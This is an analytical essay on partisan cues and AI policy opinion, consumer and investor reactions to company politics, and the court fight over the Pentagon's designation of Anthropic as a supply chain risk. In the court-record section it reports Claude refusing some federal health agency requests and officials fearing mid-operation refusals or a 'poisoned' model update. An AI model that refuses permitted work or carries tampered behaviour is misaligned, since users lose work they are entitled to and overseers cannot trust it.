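In his fourth experiment, Cohen examined how party cues change people's opinions of a policy. He showed 49 liberals a job training programme, then had them write an editorial that they believed would inform policymakers. Of those who read only about the programme, 76% wrote in favour, while 71% of those who also read that Democrats opposed it wrote against it. The second group also made relatively more mentions of features such as menial work and fewer of features such as good wages. If the same thing happens with AI, a Republican who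 hears that Anthropic wants safety tests may start to imagine slower and more bureaucratic tests than the ones in the bill, like those suggested by David Sacks's phrase "DMV for AI".

People seem to judge this influence on themselves poorly. In the first experiment, they rated the details of the plan at 5.71 out of 7 as a reason for their view, and what the typical Democrat or Republican believes at only 3.25. This makes it hard to interpret the answers of the Trump voters who told Change Research that a contractor shouldn't dictate how the military uses what it buys. That is a good reason, and it may be their real one, but asking them can't establish that.

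I would be wrong to carry these numbers over to the whole electorate.

 

The first experiment had only about nine students for each combination of plan, party and ideology, and small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate it. Cohen also selected strong partisans. His reports quoted politicians' arguments as well as their positions, but a follow-up with 29 liberals gave only the percentages and still found a drop from 5.20 to 4.07. Because the main reports gave both parties' positions, the results don't show how much of the effect came from liberals' attraction to Democrats and how much from their aversion to Republicans.

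### Following Trump in either direction

Republicans are mostly conservative, so when they agree with a conservative president they might be following either their party or their principles. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2019) separated the two by using issues on which Donald Trump had taken both sides, so they could truthfully tell some people that he held a conservative position and others that he held a liberal one. Conservatives who follow their principles should resist the liberal position even when told that Trump holds it.

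Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics and self-described conservatives were the most likely to accept his position, whatever it was. BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?*, an account from the researchers' university, describes policy positions as "quite malleable" when people learn that their party's leaders disagree with them.

Researchers could use the same design with Trump's record on AI, citing either his "hoax" remark or his accord with the companies without inventing anything.

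The result for people with little political knowledge seems to conflict with Zaller's prediction about the best informed, but every participant in an experiment sees the message. A survey experiment on AI could therefore find a large effect among people who would otherwise never have heard what Trump thinks of safety testing.

People may also resist party cues on issues they care about. *Does Issue Importance Attenuate Partisan Cue-Taking?* tested this by asking people how important each issue was in one round of interviews and what their positions were in a second. This order keeps the cues from affecting how important people say an issue is. An AI experiment could likewise measure worry about AI first, then test whether cues from Trump shift the most worried Republicans less than others.

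### The pull of one leader and the push of another

Stephen Nicholson's *Polarizing Cues* (American Journal of Political Science, 2014) describes experiments that tested attraction and aversion separately during the 2008 presidential election. He asked about immigration reform and housing foreclosures, issues on which Barack Obama and John McCain had taken the same position. One group read only the policy, a second read that Obama supported it, and a third read that McCain did.

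Support from McCain or Obama did not make voters in the candidate's own party more favourable to the policy, but it made voters in the other party more likely to oppose it. The original article, *Polarizing Cues*, also reports an experiment that found the same pattern for George W. Bush. It finds that named politicians had this effect but party labels did not.

If opinion on AI followed the same pattern, a Republican president who endorsed mandatory audits would reduce support for them among Democrats without increasing it among Republicans. Barber and Pope's results suggest otherwise, since many Republicans did follow Trump. Trump may have more influence over Republicans than McCain had. Nicholson's finding on a party's own leader also deserves less confidence than his finding on the opposing leader, because it is harder to show that an effect is absent than that it is present.

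Nicholson's results could explain why Democrats backed Anthropic more in the poll that named Pete Hegseth, but not why Republicans backed it less. The lower Republican support fits Barber and Pope's results better.

### How much the content still counts

In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), John Bullock challenged the idea that voters ignore policy. His two experiments gave people substantial information about a policy as well as the positions of party politicians. The information affected people's attitudes at least as much as the politicians' positions did, and knowing those positions didn't stop people from thinking about the policy. Bullock's conclusion depends on people having that much information, which they seldom do in real life.

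Other experiments have produced results in between. In a 2009 study, Adam Berinsky asked 4,019 US adults about military intervention in South Korea. Switching both parties from opposition to support raised public support by 12% to 22%. Changing the reasons for intervening and the likely casualties had a smaller effect, moving support by 5% to 12%.

More recently, Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, found that clear policy information made people less likely to follow party cues. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) reports that merely encouraging people to think harder about politics had no measurable effect. That fits Cohen's finding that his students read the reports carefully and followed their party anyway.

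A safety bill is probably most vulnerable to a party cue when voters know little about it except who supports it. A Republican who has heard only the phrase "Anthropic's AI bill" would need a description of the tests, the companies covered and the penalties to judge the bill on its contents. Supporters can provide that description, but voters may not read it.

### When the messenger runs a company

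*Assessing the Impact of CEO Activism* (2019), by Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel, studied the influence of chief executives using the example of Apple's Tim Cook. Cook had criticised a 2015 religious freedom law in Indiana as a licence to discriminate against gay people. In the paper's experiment on opinion, support for such a law fell when people read about the concern over discrimination. It fell by a similar amount whether the concern was attributed to Cook, to a politician or to nobody in particular, which suggests that people responded mostly to the argument and that Cook's name added little.

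People who read about his stance were more likely to say they intended to buy Apple products. The increase came from supporters of same-sex marriage, and opponents' intentions didn't measurably fall.

Employees may react differently from customers. Vanessa Burbano's *The Demotivating Effects of Communicating a Social-Political Stance* (2021) reports a field experiment on an online labour platform in which some workers learned their employer's position on a contested political issue. Workers who disagreed became less motivated, while those who agreed showed no detectable gain. AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, so this loss of motivation could matter to them even if customers do not react.

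Cook is an imperfect stand-in for Dario Amodei. The Indiana law had little to do with selling phones, whereas Amodei speaks about rules for his own product, which gives listeners an obvious reason to suspect his motives. Nearly everyone already knew Apple, but many voters would be hearing of Anthropic for the first time, so a statement by Amodei could shape their whole impression of the company.

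### A near miss on AI

No well-known experiment has yet randomly varied which party, politician or AI company is linked to an AI safety proposal. The closest is a survey by the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that opposes preemption. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, asked almost 6,200 Americans to react to statements by five public figures, with the names removed.

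Voters agreed most with Pope Leo XIV's call for the builders of AI to cultivate "moral discernment" (60%), and 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against "the working man". On Sam Altman's hopes for scientific progress, 38% agreed and 18% disagreed, and on Sacks's call to remove red tape, 35% agreed and 21% disagreed. Voters were almost evenly divided on Marc Andreessen's description of AI development as a moral obligation, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing.

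Removing the names was a sensible way to compare the messages, but it means the survey didn't measure how the speaker's identity affects responses. Democrats might have liked Hawley's sentence less with his name on it, and Republicans might have liked Sacks's more. Toscano and Stone could have tested this by showing the names to a random half of the sample. Even then, the results would have measured reactions to broad sentiments, since none of the five statements proposes a specific safety rule. The survey also drew heavily on five Republican-leaning states and Michigan, so its totals are an unreliable guide to national opinion.

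### An experiment that would settle the matter

The missing experiment would show every participant the same rule, for example that developers must let outside experts test their most powerful models before release. Researchers would randomly assign each participant a version that names no supporter or one that names Trump, a Democratic leader such as Gavin Newsom, or Amodei as a supporter. Everyone would then answer the same question about whether they support the rule. Researchers would analyse Republicans and Democrats separately, because a name that raises support in one party and lowers it in the other could leave the overall average unchanged.

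Researchers on AI would have to find a rule that all three men have supported, or invent the endorsements and tell participants so at the end. Nicholson's two candidates really did agree, and Barber and Pope used real statements. Cohen invented his reports and told the students afterwards.

The larger obstacle is the number of people. Researchers normally accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect, and want an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists. For a difference *d* between two equal groups, with support near a share *p*, the number needed in each group is approximately:

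n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power, and the square of their sum is 7.84. With support near 50% and a difference of 5 points, each group needs n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 people. Four versions and two parties make eight groups, so the experiment needs about 12,560 Republicans and Democrats, plus any independents.

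The requirement changes quickly with the size of the effect:

| What researchers want to detect | People per group within each party |
|---|---|
| A 10-point difference | about 390 |
| A 5-point difference | about 1,570 |
| A 5-point difference, with a stricter threshold because there are six comparisons with the unnamed version | about 2,420 |
| A 2.5-point difference | about 6,280 |

An ordinary poll is far too small to reliably detect a 5-point effect of Amodei's name. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 people, including 646 Democrats and 519 Republicans. If they were split among four versions, each version would have about 160 Democrats and 130 Republicans, enough to reliably detect differences of roughly 16 or 17 points but not much smaller ones. A finding of "no effect" would therefore be almost no evidence against a 5-point effect.

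An experiment needs fewer participants if a cue moves the two parties in opposite directions. If Trump's name raised Republican support by 5 points and lowered Democratic support by 5, the partisan gap would change by 10 points, and about 785 people per group would be enough to detect that change. This advantage disappears if only one party's support changes.

The version naming Amodei would be the most informative for the dispute over AI companies. If his name lowered support only among Republicans, the rule would have begun to take on the company's party label. If it lowered support by a similar amount in both parties, a better explanation would be distrust of an executive who proposes rules for his own industry, which is close to Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. Adding a fifth version that names an AI executive less associated with a party would help separate distrust of Anthropic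 from distrust of the industry, but would require another 3,140 people.

Researchers would also do better to choose a rule that divides people more evenly than required safety tests do. Support for those tests was already so high in AIPI's June poll that an endorser could raise it only slightly.

### Whether the effect outlasts the survey

Most of these experiments recorded people's answers within minutes of the cue, when it was, in Zaller's terms, the most accessible thing in their minds. Its influence could fade as other thoughts replaced it. Outside a survey, people also hear replies from the other side and can switch off the news.

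In *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes* (2017), David Broockman and Daniel Butler tested cues under more realistic conditions. They worked with state legislators who sent letters stating their positions to randomly chosen constituents, then measured opinion in a separate survey. Constituents often adopted the legislator's position, even when the letter gave little justification for it. So a cue can still affect the opinions people give in a later survey, though a letter from one's own representative is more personal than a president's post about Anthropic.

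Researchers running the AI experiment could measure how much of the effect lasts by interviewing the same people again a few weeks later without repeating the names. If a quarter of them dropped out, researchers would have to start with about 2,090 people per group to finish with 1,570. If a 5-point effect had faded by half, they would need about 6,280 per group at the second interview to detect the remaining 2.5 points.

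An experiment could also underestimate the effect of these cues. Trump and his allies have attacked Anthropic repeatedly, and repetition could build an effect that a single sentence can't. Many attentive voters also already know about the attacks, so the group that sees no name would include people whose opinions had already changed. Another mention of Amodei might barely affect them, and researchers could conclude that there was no effect when it had already happened. Asking people in an earlier interview what they have heard about the dispute would help to identify them, but only an experiment run before February 2026 could have measured their first reaction.

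## How customers and investors responded

Sales records are a better test than polls of whether people act on a company's association with a political party. Buying a car or cancelling a subscription takes money or effort, whereas people can tell a pollster that they side with Anthropic over Pete Hegseth without giving anything up. The most detailed sales evidence comes from cars and groceries, where researchers have had more time and better data than they have for AI.

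### Elon Musk and Tesla

In *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025) estimated how many US sales Tesla lost because of Elon Musk's politics. They used monthly county registrations of new electric and hybrid cars from March 2020 to April 2025, and measured each county's politics by its average Democratic vote share in the last two presidential elections. They treated October 2022, when Musk completed his purchase of Twitter (now X), as the start of his partisan reputation.

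Tesla's national sales could have stalled for many reasons, including ageing models and new competitors. Comparing Democratic with Republican counties removes the effect of any cause that influenced both groups of buyers equally. This method, called difference-in-differences, normally requires the groups to have followed parallel trends beforehand, but they hadn't. Before October 2022, the gap in monthly Tesla purchases between a hypothetical all-Democratic county and an all-Republican one grew each month by 0.147 cars per 10,000 registered vehicles. Afterwards it shrank by 0.048 a month.

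Gillingham and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. In one, they assumed that the earlier trend would have continued and attributed the whole change of 0.195 a month to Musk. By April 2025, 30 months later, that adds up to about 5.9 fewer Teslas a month per 10,000 vehicles in the all-Democratic county. Sales of other electric and hybrid cars rose by almost the same amount, so nearly every lost Tesla sale seems to have gone to a rival.

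The other method subtracted rivals' sales from Tesla's in each county before comparing counties. This removes the effect of Democrats' growing enthusiasm for electric cars in general, and the trends before October 2022 then look parallel. A buyer who switches from a Tesla to a rival counts twice, so the researchers halved the result.

Tesla lost an estimated 1.02 million car sales by one method and 1.26 million by the other, equal to 67% and 83% of its actual sales in the period. Rivals sold 17% to 22% more electric and hybrid cars as a result.

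Industry analysts contacted for Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025) were sceptical of the estimates, which imply that Tesla would have sold 1.0 to 1.1 million cars a year in the US without Musk's politics. Its US sales peaked at about 671,000 in 2023. Kenneth Gillingham replied that Tesla had planned for even more than the estimates imply. His reply addresses whether Tesla could have built that many cars, but not whether people would have bought them.

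The estimated loss of about 1 million cars depends heavily on the assumption that Democrats' preference for Teslas would have kept growing in a straight line. If it had levelled off in October 2022 for reasons unrelated to Musk, only the decline of 0.048 a month could be attributed to him, and the estimated loss would shrink to about 250,000 cars. The subtraction method doesn't need this assumption, but it would be inaccurate if rivals' newer models appealed especially to Democrats.

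Both methods also assume that Musk had no effect on Republicans. The county comparison measures only how much further Democrats moved away from Tesla than Republicans did, so if Musk had attracted Republican buyers, the estimated loss would be too high. In a YouGov poll from March 2025, 71% of Democratic voters said Musk was at least part of the reason they didn't own or want a Tesla. Only 3% of Republican voters gave him as a reason for wanting one, and 7% gave him as a reason against. Gillingham and colleagues used these answers to calculate that the assumption had changed their estimate by less than 10%. Their calculation depends on people knowing why they reject a car, and Cohen's students were poor judges of their own reasons.

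Tesla very probably lost sales among Democrats because of Musk, but the estimate of a million cars is much less certain. The poll also fits Nicholson's finding that voters react more to the other party's leader than to their own. A company can therefore lose one party's customers without gaining the other's.

### A grocery boycott that faded

In July 2020 Robert Unanue, chief executive of the Latin food company Goya, praised Trump at the White House. Prominent Latinos called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters organised a "buycott", urging people to buy more. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2022) used household purchase records to measure the combined effect. Goya's sales rose by 22%, but the increase disappeared within three weeks. In heavily Republican counties, sales rose by 56.4%.

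News coverage gave a misleading picture of how customers responded. Of more than 1,500 news stories with Goya in the headline, only 18 mentioned the buycott, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023). Latino customers, the core of Goya's business, didn't cut their purchases. SciTechDaily reports that the boycott had a modest effect in heavily Democratic counties for up to eight weeks, and that the new Republican customers did not keep buying.

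Anna Tuchman explains the imbalance by noting that only 7% of American households regularly bought Goya products and could stop, while anyone else could start. By that reasoning, ChatGPT was much more exposed to a boycott than Goya because so many people used it, and Claude had more customers to gain than to lose. Tuchman also thinks boycotts may have larger or longer effects on products that other people can see, such as cars. A chatbot on a phone, like a tin of beans, is less visible to others.

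### Claude's rise and the campaign against ChatGPT

Claude became the top free iPhone app in the United States on Saturday 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's order. ChatGPT still had more downloads that weekend, although Axios described Claude as first in US app downloads. Digiday's *How Anthropic's Pentagon refusal is paying off* cites counts from the traffic-tracking firm Similarweb of 312,210 downloads for ChatGPT and 185,510 for Claude on the Sunday. Claude did not lead across all US phones until Monday 2 March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Even then, it was fifth on Google Play, the main Android app store, where Fortune (2026) found ChatGPT in second place.

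Many ChatGPT users were angry about OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, and some posted guides to deleting an account. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) cites figures from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower showing that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% on the Saturday and one-star reviews by 775%.

The increase in reviews is less dramatic in absolute numbers. Lee reports that one-star reviews doubled again on Sunday and rose 480% on Monday, to just over 5,000. This implies about 50 on Friday, 430 on Saturday and 860 on Sunday, so the 775% rise came from a few hundred extra reviews.

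ChatGPT had far more users than Claude. Similarweb estimated that Claude had 11.3 million daily app users on 2 March, according to TechCrunch's *Claude's consumer growth surge continues after Pentagon deal debacle*, and that ChatGPT had 250.5 million, according to AIChief. Those figures give a ratio of 22 to 1, while Lee puts it at 60 to 1, so the estimates are rough. At either ratio, Claude could have doubled its audience without ChatGPT noticeably shrinking.

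QuitGPT, a group organising the boycott, claimed 2.5 million participants. FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that the total included people who had only pledged to leave or shared news of their boycott. Even if all 2.5 million had left, they would have made up less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* considers a case in which ChatGPT loses 10 million users, 5% of them paying. If those subscribers each paid $20 a month, OpenAI would lose $120 million a year, or 0.4% of an annual revenue target of about $30 billion.

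### Party, principle or publicity

The president's attack also gave Claude publicity, and many people must have tried it because it was in the news. Tuchman raised the same possibility about Goya. Claude's growth also began before the dispute peaked, with the app rising from 124th place on Apple's chart on 28 January to the top 20 for most of February. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), the March edition of a monthly brief on app use, attributes the growth mainly to product improvements and advertising campaigns. The share of users abandoning Claude had already fallen from 55% in August 2025 to 36% in February, which suggests that the product had improved.

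Claude's paid subscriptions more than doubled in early 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI*, which describes card data from about 28 million US consumers. The steepest rise began in late January, weeks before Trump's order, and continued through February.

The dispute clearly contributed to the growth in Claude's downloads. Its US downloads rose by 37% on 27 February and by another 51% the next day, while downloads of Google's Gemini, which was not involved, rose by 9% over the same two days. Uninstalls of ChatGPT are the best evidence of deliberate choice, because people who were merely curious about Claude had no reason to delete ChatGPT.

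Even customers who chose deliberately may not have chosen for partisan reasons. Someone who deleted ChatGPT might have been a Democrat reacting against Trump, or a Republican who disliked mass surveillance. None of the published app figures separates users by party, but app-tracking firms could get closer to an answer by copying the Tesla study and comparing downloads in Democratic and Republican counties. Publicity alone should have raised Claude's downloads in both, whereas a partisan response should have raised them much more in Democratic counties and perhaps lowered them in Republican ones.

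### Whether the change lasted

Claude's gains lasted far longer than Goya's. Its share of daily US users of the main chatbot apps was about 1.5% in January 2026 and nearly 4% in February. It reached 13.1% in April, according to the May edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). The September edition, Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), puts it at 16.6% in July and 14.4% in August. By then new downloads had slowed sharply, but many earlier users were still using the app. Monthly downloads were 57% below their March high, compared with a fall of 28.3% for the eight leading chatbots combined.

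The boycott had little visible effect on ChatGPT's share. The share had fallen from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026, or about 2.5 points a month, while Gemini's roughly doubled. It then fell more slowly, to 38.1% in April, or about 2 points a month. If the boycott had driven away large numbers of users, the decline should have sped up. Apptopia reported in July that ChatGPT's share had risen in June for the first time in eleven months, though only because other apps lost users faster.

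Most of Claude's new users don't seem to have left ChatGPT. Apptopia (2026) found that the proportion of Claude users who also used ChatGPT rose from 58.3% in January to 65.8% in May. If many people had left ChatGPT in protest, that proportion should have fallen. The most likely explanation is that the dispute introduced many people to Claude, and they kept using it alongside ChatGPT because they found it useful.

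It is harder to tell whether these customers made up for the lost government business. Anthropic would need about 830,000 extra subscribers paying $20 a month for a year to replace the Pentagon contract's maximum of $200 million. The card data show how fast subscriptions grew, but the growth rate alone isn't enough to tell whether the dispute brought in that many people.

### Share prices after a president's attack

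Researchers can estimate how much investors think an attack will cost a publicly traded company, usually with an event study. They first work out how the company's shares normally move with the market, typically from about 250 earlier trading days. They then calculate the abnormal return, which is the actual return minus the expected one. Suppose a share usually moves 1.2 times as much as the market. If the market falls by 1% on the day of an attack, the share's expected return is −1.2%. If the share actually falls by 2%, the abnormal return is −0.8%.

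Trump's tweets about listed companies during his first term gave researchers many events to study. Ge, Kurov and Wolfe (2018) examined the early tweets in *Stock Market Reactions to Presidential Statements*. Brans and Scholtens (2020) covered two years of them in *Under his thumb*, and Machus, Mestel and Theissen (2021) covered nearly three years in *Heroes, just for one day*.

| Study | Sample | Abnormal return | Duration |
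|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | 34 events, November 2016 to July 2017 | About 1.14% in the direction of the tweet, before Trump's inauguration | Reversed over the following days |
| Brans and Scholtens | 100 tweets, November 2016 to November 2018 | −0.37% on the day of a negative tweet and −0.71% the next day | Not measured after the second day |
| Machus and colleagues | 99 events, November 2016 to July 2019 | −0.6% on the day of a negative tweet | No lasting effect |

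The two-day fall that Brans and Scholtens found would be about $1.1 billion for a company worth $100 billion. But they assumed that investors couldn't see the tweets coming, and the tweets may not have caused the whole fall. Machus and colleagues found that shares were already dropping in the two days before a negative tweet, as they would if Trump were commenting on companies already in trouble.

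Machus and colleagues looked at share prices minute by minute to isolate the effect of the tweets. After 11 negative tweets posted during trading hours, prices fell by an average of 0.21% within the minute and by about 0.4% in total over the next half hour. Those drops are hard to attribute to older news, but they are small. Scharnowski (2026), who also studied tweets from Trump's first term, found that on average they didn't move prices in either direction for more than about two seconds.

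Investors may have learned that many of Trump's earlier threats came to nothing. They have more reason to react when a president can quickly carry out what he posts. In February 2025, when Trump was posting about tariffs, JPMorgan found that about 10% of his recent posts had moved markets (Fortune, 2025). His attack on Anthropic came with an order to federal agencies, so the small effects of his old tweets probably understate what a listed company in Anthropic's position would have lost.

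### Companies without a share price

Anthropic and OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in February 2026, so researchers could not run an event study on either company. Amazon and Google, which have invested in Anthropic, are listed, but their share prices depend mainly on their other businesses. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly only since 19 November 2026. Researchers who want the usual 250 days of earlier trading will have to wait until late 2027 to measure how its share price responds to a new attack.

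Funding rounds are a poor measure of how investors responded to a political attack on a company. They record the price a few investors agreed to pay, often months after the previous round, when sales, products and the market may all have changed. A higher valuation after an attack could mean the attack did no harm, or that the company would have been worth even more without it. The price also doesn't show whether other investors stayed away for political reasons.

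Sales to businesses are more informative, because managers have to decide whether a supplier in a fight with the government is worth the risk. Digiday cites purchasing data from Ramp, which handles corporate spending. In March 2026, 56% of organisations that bought generative AI were paying Anthropic, up from 29% a year earlier, while 84% were paying OpenAI. Nearly all of that year came before Trump's order, so the increase doesn't show that businesses rewarded Anthropic for its refusal. The two shares add up to 140%, so at least 40% of these organisations were paying both companies. These customers can move work from one company to the other without cancelling either contract, and a count of customers wouldn't show the change.

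## The court record of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon barred its contractors from using Claude in their work for it. Anthropic sued in two courts, and the court record includes emails, a memo and sworn statements by officials. These are better evidence of why the government acted than polls or sales figures, but the two courts drew opposite conclusions from them.

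### From contract to lawsuit

The fullest account of events is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The July 2025 contract, which was to run for two years, expanded the relationship. Anthropic's rules for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

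That autumn the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the same term into any Pentagon contract for AI services, so the demand applied to other AI companies too.

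Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term or be designated a supply chain risk. That designation would treat Claude as too dangerous to use, yet he also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

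Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. Trump posted his order to federal agencies at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and went further than Trump, writing that no company that did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

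The Pentagon did the paperwork afterwards. Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page memo on 2 March explaining why Anthropic was a risk. Hegseth signed the formal decision the next day, designating the company under two laws. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued on 9 March, challenging one designation in San Francisco and the other in Washington.

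### The case for military control and the case for limits

The Pentagon argues first that elected officials should make military decisions. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress, which writes the laws that restrain them. A supplier that adds its own restrictions gains some control over operations without being elected. Hegseth called this control a "veto power".

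Officials also had practical worries. Michael said in a sworn statement that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. A commander under attack may not have time for that. Then an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation in a conversation with one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says that press reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Amodei later assured officials that Anthropic had no objection, but they could still wonder whether it would object to a future operation.

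Officials also feared that a future version of Claude could fail in the middle of an operation. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and in 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Testers may not find every task a model will refuse, because AI models are opaque.

Anthropic replied that it was describing the limits of its product. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem.

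Anthropic's reliability argument is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. A manufacturer can warn against flying its helicopter above a certain altitude without trying to take over military decisions. But Amodei objected to surveillance partly because even a reliable system could harm Americans' privacy, and it is easier to argue that Congress should decide questions of privacy.

Even if the Pentagon was right about military control, it could have stopped buying Claude without calling Anthropic a security risk. The government answered that contractors might still build Claude into what they sold to the military. Lin was unconvinced, because Michael's memo had not mentioned this problem and ordinary procurement rules already limit the use of barred subcontractors.

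### The three-part test for retaliation

The First Amendment protects criticism of the government, and officials may not punish it by taking away a company's business. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard the Washington case, set out a three-part test for such claims in a passage that Reason reprinted. The company has to prove that:

1. it engaged in protected speech;
2. the government took a materially adverse action against it; and
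3. the speech caused that action.

Lin used a slightly different version of the test. Its second part requires the company to prove that the action would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, and its third that the speech was a "substantial motivating factor" in the action. If the company proves all three parts, the government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

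Suppose a city drops a caterer that has criticised the mayor and also failed a hygiene inspection. The criticism made no difference if the city drops every caterer that fails, but it probably mattered if the city keeps others that failed. If nobody can tell whether it mattered, the result may depend on who has the burden of proof. In that case, the city loses under Lin's version once the caterer has shown that criticism was a substantial motive, while the caterer loses under the appeals court's wording.

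Both courts agreed that Anthropic had met the first two parts. In California the government had argued that statements tied to a contract negotiation were not protected speech. Lin rejected this, citing a 2024 ruling in favour of the National Rifle Association, in which the Supreme Court said that officials do not escape the First Amendment by targeting a speaker's business relationships. The case matters for jawboning generally, because officials often apply that kind of pressure through business relationships.

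### Lin's evidence that officials punished criticism

Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic. She relied partly on what officials wrote. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". In his memo, which was supposed to assess a security risk, Michael complained that Anthropic had acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and used the negotiations for its own public relations.

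Michael's memo was hard to reconcile with his other actions and those of White House officials. On 4 March, two days after he had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, he emailed Amodei about the contract that "we are very close here". In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Officials who expected sabotage would have had little reason to do either.

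The government's explanation also changed. Michael first swore that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. But once Claude is running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic can't change the model, turn it off or see what users type. The government then dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so the only remaining difference was that the government didn't trust Anthropic.

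The government said it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had quietly refused the contract term. Lin found this contradictory because the government had also argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, so accepting the term would not have removed the supposed danger. The contradiction weakens the government's account but does not disprove it, since officials might reasonably think that a company that had freely accepted "all lawful uses" would have less reason to tamper with its model.

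The process gave Lin further grounds for suspicion. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. He finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Lin also found no sign that officials had considered milder measures, which the law requires, and ruled that they had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond beforehand. Amodei's leaked staff message probably played no part in the designation, because it became public only on 4 March.

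### The appeals court's evidence that the contract caused the exclusion

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion.

Their main evidence was the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon awarded it a contract in July 2025 and sought more business with it. Officials kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons in democracies, and they acted only after he had finally refused their term.

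The majority read Hegseth's post differently from Lin. The judges wrote that insults like his were seldom a sound basis for deciding whether an official action was lawful. In any case, most of the post was about the contract. Hegseth called Anthropic's conduct a textbook case of how not to do business with the Pentagon and repeated his demand for access for every lawful purpose.

Katsas and Rao had shown doubts about Anthropic's case well before the ruling. At the hearing in May they asked whether the court could second-guess Hegseth's judgement at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In April the same panel, including the judge who later dissented, had declined to suspend the designation. The panel weighed financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing military technology during an active conflict.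 Judges who start from that position need strong evidence of bad motive to overrule a defence secretary.

### The same history supports both accounts

For about two years, Anthropic campaigned for AI safety and kept its limits on military use, and the Pentagon did not punish it for either. Lin concluded that the limits alone could not have caused the designation, because officials had tolerated them. The majority used the same reasoning to conclude that the advocacy could not have caused it. The timing supports both conclusions about equally.

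In early 2026, the Pentagon made "all lawful uses" a firm requirement and the disagreement became public. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei both refused the term and publicly criticised it, so Trump's action a day later fits both explanations.

Michael's memo is more useful because it gives reasons in order. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms and rose again when it asked for an approval role. He then cited the press campaign, and after that the question about the military operation. The memo is good evidence that criticism contributed to the decision, but it doesn't establish what the Pentagon would have done to a company that refused quietly.

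The breadth of the punishment is the best evidence for Lin's view. A dispute over a military contract doesn't explain why the agency that oversees housing finance had to stop using Claude, or why a defence supplier could not use it for unrelated work. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to impose the restriction on suppliers. However, the appeals court was reviewing only Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work, which a buyer worried about reliability might well have ordered.

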